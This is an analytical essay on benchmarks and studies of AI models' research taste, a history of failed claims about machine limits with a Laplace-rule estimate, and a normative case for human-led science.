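*IdeaTaste* uses a different record, the projects that researchers took up. Six language models that could search papers published through 2025 together wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of AI research, including machine learning systems and code generation. The benchmark compares these proposals with papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

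One score divides the number of works that a proposal and a paper both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. If each cites 30 works and they share 10, they cite 50 different works in total, so the score is 10/50, or 0.2. Another score measures overlap in ideas. One language model splits each idea into its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and another checks which parts match. A match on the research plan counts for more than a match on the problem, because fewer papers share a plan.

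The models reached about 26 percent of the human level on citations and 18 percent on ideas. The human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another. For ideas in machine learning systems it is 13.6 out of 100, so 18 percent of it is a very small overlap. The comparison somewhat favors people, because a researcher writing in June 2026 could read that spring's papers and the models could not search for them. But the four models that may have seen 2026 papers in training matched fewer human ideas than the two that could not have, so advance knowledge doesn't seem to have helped much.

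To find out whether the unmatched proposals were bad or just different, eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers on a scale of 0 to 100, without knowing which were which.

| Source | Soundness | Contribution | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 49.8 | 54.0 | 70.7 | 49.5 |
| All AI proposals | 38.5 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.0 | 63.5 | 61.7 | 46.9 |
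| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5 | 17.7 | 35.9 | 22.5 |

Proposals without a human counterpart scored 26 points below the papers on expected success, while those with one scored 15 points below. This suggests that most of the proposals without a counterpart were weaker ideas, not opportunities that people had overlooked. However, the review was only partly blind, since reviewers labeled 86 percent of the proposals and 39 percent of the papers as AI-generated. The papers also had an advantage because researchers mostly publish projects that worked, while nobody had tried the proposals.

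The table also shows that a high score on the benchmark's main measure, matching human ideas, does not guarantee good proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but reviewers liked its proposals least. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, yet its proposals scored higher than the human papers on soundness and contribution. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 16 proposals from each model.

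The models came closer to people in choosing problems than in proposing approaches. For example, one problem was the time it takes to move the many specialized parts of some large neural networks in and out of memory. Human researchers retrained the component that chooses which parts to use so that it would reuse recent ones. One of the tested models addressed the same problem but left the network unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need next. *IdeaTaste* concludes that the models' greater weakness is turning a known problem into a workable approach.

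That is nearly the opposite of Hassabis's view that asking the right question is the hardest part. But a benchmark built on a field's next few months of papers mostly tests the ability to join a line of work the field already recognizes, which is much easier than posing a question nobody has thought of. Also, none of the six models was among the strongest public ones in November 2026.

### What researchers prefer

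Another approach is to ask experts which projects they would choose. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, which ten researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model is right if it prefers the proposal that the researcher scored higher.

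The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time. Most other models did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 77 percent by checking each preference against the scores of other researchers. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, the estimate was 83 percent.

This gap is real, but it applies to unusually clear choices. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why they disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, somebody had misread the proposal. In 23 percent, the researchers made different factual predictions, such as how widely a technique would work, which an experiment could settle. In 21 percent, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease, and an experiment could not determine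 how much each should count.

Some of Fable 5's errors seem to come from a correctable habit. Each proposal answered a question, and both people and models were asked not to judge how well it did so, but models did anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies about 23 percent on the 18 pairs that answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

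A reader of the post by Baig and colleagues objected that the test gave the researchers too few resources to form a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A scientist choosing a project for the next year would read the background literature and perhaps run a small trial.

Experts may disagree about which proposal is better. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare 15 pairs of proposals each. Some chose opposite proposals from the same pair, as can happen when one researcher cares more about new concepts and another about broad usefulness. A model that gives one answer per pair cannot match both researchers.

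Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this disagreement in *SoundnessBench* by testing only whether models can judge a proposal's soundness. They turned 1,099 conference submissions back into proposals and used the reviewers' soundness scores as the answer key. Models tend to rate unsound ideas as sound, according to *IdeaTaste*. Soundness is only a minimum requirement, since a sound study can still answer a question that nobody needs answered.

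Trehan and Chopra used scientists' own plans as the correct answers. They collected 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 recent machine learning papers. One step in each pair was recommended in the paper itself, and the other came from a similar paper. In one example, researchers had trained an AI agent to answer questions from biomedical papers. They wanted to let the agent follow citations and check how reliable a source was. The alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agent's decisions.

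Each of eight models saw every pair in both orders. They chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0 to 67.5 percent of pairs, depending on the model, and the alternative both times in 15.0 to 36.2 percent. In the rest, the choice changed with the order. The models tended to choose the alternative on the same pairs, and on 24 pairs at least four of the eight chose it both times. In a small trial, ten people picked the authors' direction in 61 percent of their choices, but each saw only one order, so this figure isn't comparable with the models' figures.

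Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choices as correct, and their data supports this caution. A simple rule that picks whichever option is closer in wording and subject to the project description would agree with the authors on 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80 percent. That is higher agreement than any model reached, though the rule involves no taste. An author may also list a direction as future work without intending to pursue it.

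### Running every proposal

In the tests above, nobody carried out both options, so we can't tell which choice would have turned out better. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested all the options, using small experiments. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, every model proposed five inexpensive experiments and ranked them by how worthwhile they seemed, once working alone and once as a team of copies. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 proposed experiments, including those ranked last.

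Three models audited the results, judging whether each experiment was valid and how valuable it was, and two models searched for similar earlier work. By these standards, 194 of the experiments were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed about two-thirds of all the experiments that did so, which suggests that averages across models can hide large differences in originality.

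The models were not as good at choosing among their own ideas. Their first choice was the auditors' favorite 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But the experiment they had written first was the auditors' favorite about as often. Models tended to write the obvious experiments first and rank them in roughly the same order. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of a mathematical argument, whether they worked alone or in teams.

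The proxy here is the auditors' opinion. They saw the results, which is an advantage over judging a proposal. But two of the three were also models being tested. The auditors tended to favor obvious follow-ups and experiments whose outcomes matched the stated prediction. A human auditor might have valued a surprising failure more. Kanke had no human baseline either, so the 38 percent does not show whether researchers would have ranked the experiments better. The models also knew that every experiment would be run, so their rankings had no consequences.

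### Whole projects

Taste matters throughout a project, because a researcher must decide when to pursue an idea, when to drop it and when the evidence is good enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data in a table no longer resembles the data the model handled before.

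An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work. They gave one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the other 1, a strong rejection.

The agent ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault itself, so engineering did not cause its failure. Before the test, nine of eleven expert collaborators had expected it to get stuck on errors it could not resolve, which was too pessimistic. The collaborators were closer on the overall result, giving a median 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

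Both reviewers said that the agent's initial hypotheses resembled their own. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets, rejected them and settled for weaker ones. On the persona question, it planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after about 5. On the other question, it tried a handful of signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that work, called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses along the way, but the agent mostly added caveats instead of trying a better design. It left more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

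This fits the pattern in *IdeaTaste*, where models came closer to people on the problem than on what to do about it. It also suggests that a model can recognize a fault in its research without being able to judge how serious it is.

The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have favored their own approaches. Favoritism probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the agent's own final reviews were negative too. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. But the test covered only two research questions, both supplied by people, and stronger models have appeared since. The researchers plan a larger test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

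Kirgis and colleagues chose these reviewers because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When the conference had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that gets in. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, instead reported all four of their attempts to have AI agents produce a paper. One was accepted at a conference that required AI systems as first authors, and the other three failed before they got that far.

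### Why agreement is not enough

Many of these tests reward a model for making the same choices as people. Suppose experts pick the better of two projects 70 percent of the time. A flawless model would score only 70 percent, because it would disagree with the experts whenever they were wrong, while a model that copied their choices, mistakes included, would score 100 percent. If the experts did no better than chance, the flawless model would score about 50 percent.

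Low agreement with experts therefore counts against a model only to the extent that the experts are right, and neither TASTE nor the study of next steps measured whether they were. The models tested so far probably have weaker taste than good researchers, since reviewers also preferred the human papers in the blind review and rejected both of the agent's papers. But as models improve, it will become harder to tell from agreement alone whether a model that disagrees with experts has bad taste or has found something they missed.

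A test against later outcomes could tell them apart. People and models would have to choose from the same options with the same information, and testers would have to record the choices before anyone knew the results. Researchers would then carry out both the chosen and the rejected projects, without knowing who had picked which. Judges would need several measures of success, such as whether other teams could repeat the result and whether anyone used it, because any single measure can favor fashionable projects.

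Such a test would take a lot of work. If 20 percent of the projects chosen by people turned out to be valuable, compared with 30 percent of those chosen by a model, the test would need about 300 projects from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Researchers in the follow-up to *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* spent roughly 100 hours per project. At that rate, the 600 projects would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work for one person. The judges might then have to wait years to see which results mattered.

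Past research is an easier source of outcomes. Fan and colleagues give one model the outcomes of past research directions and use this information to correct the scoring rules of another model, which is given only the original proposal. As with old grant proposals, though, outcomes are known only for the directions researchers pursued.

Kanke suggests giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own small experiments, letting it change its plans after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget. This would give the choices consequences and supply the missing human baseline. The test could be done in days, but only for questions where a few days are enough to find out whether a choice was good.

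## What the cases share and where they differ

Machines have overturned at least nine definite claims about what they could not do, some completely and some in part. The table omits claims too vague to score, such as Brooks's remark about automatic programming.

| Claim | Date | Reason given | Outcome | Years until overturned | What people claimed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs will play crudely or get stuck (Dreyfus) | 1965 | They cannot sense where to look | Overturned, 1997 | 32 | Critics: Go is the true test |
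| Major progress on games like Go needs an entirely different kind of computer (Dreyfus) | 1965 | Counting out moves is not enough | Overturned, 2016 | 51 | Hassabis: there are more levels of creativity |
| No general mechanical rules lead from data to hypotheses (Hempel) | 1966 | Most theories use concepts that are not in the data | Overturned in part, by 2026 | 60 | Bao and colleagues: people still frame the questions |
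| No program that only plays chess will beat everyone (Hofstadter) | 1979 | It would take general intelligence | Overturned, 1997 | 18 | Hofstadter: Deep Blue reveals nothing about how people play |
| Models can write snippets but not whole programs | 2021 | Codex did worse with each added step | Overturned, 2022 | 1 | Others: they cannot work in a real codebase |
| Models cannot work in a real codebase | 2023 | The best one fixed 1.96 percent of real bugs | Overturned, by 2026 | 3 | Others: they cannot choose what to build |
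| The right question and hypothesis must come from people (Hassabis) | 2024 | AI only finds patterns in data | Overturned in part, 2025 | Under 1 | Hassabis: taste is the hardest thing to mimic |
| FrontierMath will resist AI for several years (Tao) | 2024 | The problems are extremely challenging | Overturned in part, 2025 | 1 | Tao: AI will help least with putting proofs in their most natural form |
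| AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples | July 2026 | The summer's best-known results were disproofs | Overturned, November 2026 | Under 1 | De Toffoli and Duede: a proof must give people insight |

Only Hofstadter, Hassabis and Tao made both the old claim and the new one. The other rows pair claims by different people, so they show how the argument shifted, not that anyone kept changing position.

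The claims from 1979 and earlier lasted 18 to 60 years, while those since 2021 lasted at most three years. Such claims may now fail sooner, but part of the difference comes from how the cases were selected. The table includes only recent claims that have already failed, and one made in 2021 cannot have lasted more than five years.

### Checkable tasks fell first

Seven of the nine claims are about games, code or mathematics, where a program can score an attempt quickly. The other two, Hempel's and Hassabis's, are about hypotheses, and machines have overturned them only in part.

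François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, suggested an explanation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), before most of this evidence existed. He wrote that AI had succeeded only at narrow tasks, perhaps because those were the only tasks for which researchers could define their goal precisely and measure progress toward it.

How easily a result can be checked only partly explains when machines caught up with people. Chess and Go have equally clear winners, but machines took 19 years longer to beat the best players at Go. Simon and Newell's program was proving theorems in 1956, when a proof was already easier to check than most scientific work, yet machines solved few famous open problems over the next 70 years. A reliable score speeds up progress only once developers have a machine that can learn from it.

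Observations of machine progress are also biased toward skills that are easy to check. Suppose machines overtook people at proving theorems and at choosing research fields on the same day. Mathematicians could confirm the proofs within weeks, but it might take ten years to show that the machine's choice of fields was better. Anyone who listed the remaining human skills in the meantime would wrongly include choosing fields. TasteVal partly avoids this bias because its testers had a reliable score even when they hid it from the models, and the models still seemed to do worse when they couldn't see it.

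### Machines took another route

Many of the failed claims were based on how people do the task. Dreyfus argued that programs leave out basic human ways of processing information, such as telling the essential from the accidental. That may well have been true of Deep Blue, but it won anyway by looking much further ahead. Self-driving cars similarly avoided Levy and Murnane's objection by learning from recorded driving instead of following written rules.

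Optimists made the same mistake. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story from February 1996, reports why Simon thought his forecast of a computer chess champion had failed. He had expected programs to succeed through selectivity, a sense of where to look, and had not understood that brute force would make them as good as people.

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) admits that a year earlier he had told his students that a victory like Deep Blue's was many years away. He argues that introspection is a poor guide to how thinking works. In his example, a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. The player is aware only of the right one coming to mind, which people call insight. If a computer did the same, people could watch it work through the positions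 one by one and would call it blind.

A machine with weaker research taste than a scientist could compensate by running more experiments. If an experienced scientist's experiments succeed one time in five and a machine's one time in fifty, the machine needs ten times as many experiments per success. The two are equally good value if each of the machine's experiments costs a tenth as much. Running more experiments may explain part of the lead Anthropic's agents had over two human researchers, but it is not a realistic approach for clinical trials.

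AlphaGo fits this explanation poorly, because its combination of quick judgment and search resembled Dreyfus's own description of a human player. The explanation is also too easy to apply, since anyone can say that machines may find an unexpected way to do a task, even one they will never master. It is a good reason to distrust arguments that machines must do a task the way people do, but it cannot be used to predict which task they will master next.

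### Splitting the skill and renaming the rest

A third explanation is that once machines can do part of a skill, people call the remaining part the real skill. The best-known description of this habit comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who said around 1970 that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". That is the wording in his *CV*, but people usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they think anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Others later named this the AI effect.

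Hofstadter openly revised his view of chess. In 1979 he considered it a creative activity comparable to writing music or literature. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov but lost their first match, he told the New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought," and said he now realized that it didn't. He still considered music and literature distinctively human, because he thought they had an emotional depth that chess lacks.

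In the same story, the philosopher John Searle called chess trivial because every position has a best move and neither player has hidden information. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested Go, though Searle's objection applies equally to that game.

Mathematicians faced a similar choice after OpenAI's release of October 2026. In reactions collected by Proofs and Prompts, Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians have to think about what the good conjectures should be as well as solve open problems, and Roman Sauer warned that retreating to whatever currently seems human "will force us into a diminishing role".

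In *提问、品味、创造力…所谓人类“护城河”正在按月过期*, the Chinese essayist 小兔子斯嘉丽 (2026) compares such retreats to the "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science cannot yet explain. People likewise treat whatever machines cannot yet do as the essence of being human.

Narrowing a claim can also be an honest response to new evidence. Before 1997, it was reasonable to expect a machine that could beat Kasparov to be intelligent in other ways, since people who play that well can also discuss the game. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play that well without being able to discuss the game. McDermott noted that it could not recognize a chess piece or talk about a game it had just won. He called Deep Blue only "a little bit" intelligent because he thought breadth was the essence of intelligence.

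Some of the disagreement is about words. Hofstadter said that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite, that denying Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies. They agreed about what the machine did but not about whether to call it thinking. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, treats the meaning of "intelligent" as a matter of usage, which changes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes intelligence as a concept that is open to revision as new cases arise and that rival parties interpret in their own favor.

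AI researchers have also changed their standard for success. According to *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), they once judged a system by how far its accuracy fell short of 100 percent, and later by how far it rose above zero.

Learning can be distinguished from evasion partly by whether people admit that the old claim failed and say what would count against the new one. Hofstadter did both after Kasparov's 1996 match against Deep Blue, when he said he would find it terrible if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level. Davis, writing after the same match, accepted that events had disproved Hofstadter's wording but thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. Davis added that the essential point would hold even if a later program overcame this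 human advantage. Deep Blue beat Kasparov the following year, but no chess result could have counted against the claim as Davis framed it.

Su is right that some people use "taste" to mean whatever work machines leave to humans, but the word means more than that. Poincaré in 1908 and Brooks in 1986 stressed the importance of choosing well, long before machines could do the rest of the work.

### The argument from past failures

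It is tempting to infer from this record that the claim about taste will fall too. Written out, the argument is:

1. People claimed that machines could not play chess or Go at the highest level, write software, prove important new theorems or form hypotheses.
2. Machines have since done all of these things.
3. The claim that machines will not acquire research taste is like those earlier claims.
4. Therefore, machines will probably acquire research taste.

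The first two premises are true, but the argument depends heavily on the third. As with the earlier claims, people often defend the claim about taste by pointing to intuition that nobody can put into words. Unlike in the earlier cases, the results of good taste are slow and hard to check.

The claims on the list were also remembered because they failed. Hardy's statement about provable formulas also concerned the limits of mechanical methods, but it has since been proved and cannot be overturned. Anyone who denied in 1958 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years was right too, but such forecasts seldom appear on these lists.

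Vague claims are also missing from the record, because they can't be scored as failures. Popper and Penrose, for example, said nothing about machines that was definite enough to score. The record is therefore most informative about people who made precise claims, whereas many current statements about taste are vague.

The nine failed predictions are also not independent. Deep Blue accounts for two of them, AlphaGo for one, and language models for the other six, so they are closer to three pieces of evidence than nine.

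Laplace's rule of succession shows how much these choices matter. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it in the eighteenth century to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it will happen next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so even an unbroken run never implies certainty. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and alike, and that every possible success rate was equally likely at the start.

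Here a "success" is a claim that has fallen. At least five definite claims still stand:

- Hardy's claim about provable formulas
- Zahavy's claim that language models cannot make the leap to new axioms
- Hassabis's claim that today's systems could not derive general relativity from the knowledge of 1911
- the claim that machines cannot choose what to build as well as skilled people
- the claim that machines cannot build mathematical theories

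| List | Fallen | Total | Estimated chance that the next claim falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine overturned claims | 9 | 9 | 10/11, or 91% |
| Those nine and the five that stand | 9 | 14 | 10/16, or 63% |
| The same fourteen, counting only claims completely overturned | 6 | 14 | 7/16, or 44% |

Counting the nine failures as three advances and the five standing claims separately gives 4/10, or 40 percent. But the claims about axioms, general relativity and theories also overlap, and counting those three as one gives 4/8, or 50 percent.

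The estimate depends largely on who draws up the list, because an enthusiast or a skeptic could probably collect twenty more claims supporting their view in an afternoon. Adding twenty fallen claims to the fourteen would raise the estimate to 83 percent, and adding twenty that still stand would lower it to 28 percent.

The claims that still stand have also had less time to fail. Most date from 2026, whereas machines took decades to overturn Dreyfus's, so counting them as survivors understates the chance that they will eventually fail. A better method would be to follow every item on a list written before anyone knew the outcomes. The milestones in Grace's 2016 survey come close, but they are still a selection, and different tasks could have given a different result.

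Past failed predictions count most against the claim that taste will remain human because nobody can imagine how a machine would have it. Poincaré, Brooks, and Levy and Murnane all found it hard to imagine how a machine could do something that machines later did or worked around. But these failures don't show how soon machines will acquire a skill, so they give little reason to doubt the narrower prediction that people will choose research problems better than machines for the next three years.

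### What people ought to keep doing

小兔子斯嘉丽 ends by asking what people want to keep for themselves if machines could do everything better. Someone might accept that a machine has better judgment and still insist on making a decision because "it is still my life", and no result about machine capabilities can refute that position.

The survival of professional Go gives only limited guidance about science. As djbinder points out, Go players can keep competing with each other no matter how strong programs become, but a theorem stays proven once anyone has proved it.

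Heidari and Mohseni make a detailed normative case for human science. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. They write that people should use the answers, but that nobody could say why a vaccine worked or carry on if the oracle disappeared. They argue that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding", pursued in service of human ends and values.

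Understanding in this sense requires more than following an explanation. People must also be able to challenge a claim and to keep the necessary skills without depending entirely on one AI system. No individual has to understand everything, but the community must hold the understanding among its members and pass it on to new ones. Heidari and Mohseni turn this into a test with two parts:

- Scientists may delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the results, and will keep the skills to do so.
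- Accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

Under this test, an AI system may suggest and rank research questions, but a named researcher must choose one, give reasons and take responsibility for the choice. People would still choose the problems even if a machine had better taste than every living scientist, so their continued role would not be evidence that they chose better.

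The test also changes how scientists would record machine results. Heidari and Mohseni class a computer-checked proof as "verified" but not "understood" until mathematicians can explain it, criticize it and extend its methods. Aaronson gives a practical reason to do that work. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind OpenAI's 372 results could put them to new uses, some of them practical. But he notes that this reason would not persuade anyone happy to let AI do the understanding and applying too.

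The strongest objection is still that patients may die if insisting on human-led research delays a cure. The value of understanding might be a good reason for individuals to do science, but not for funders to pay for slower science.

Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use proven treatments before anyone could explain them. In an emergency, they would even let AI do the research without people understanding it, but only if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives make the decision democratically, scientists disclose that decision, and the results get priority for later study.

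These rules reduce the loss, but Heidari and Mohseni concede that they "do not remove the cost altogether". Suppose a funder supports 100 teams that together find ten new treatments a year with AI. If 20 teams switch to explaining treatments that already work, the rest will find about eight. Losing two treatments a year might be worthwhile if the explanations revealed a hidden danger in a treatment that millions of people take. Heidari and Mohseni would start with findings whose failure would do serious harm or that many other findings depend on, because explaining these is most likely to be worth the loss. For other findings, the case depends more on valuing understanding for its own sake and on wanting society to govern itself, and a patient waiting for one of the two missing treatments could reasonably disagree.
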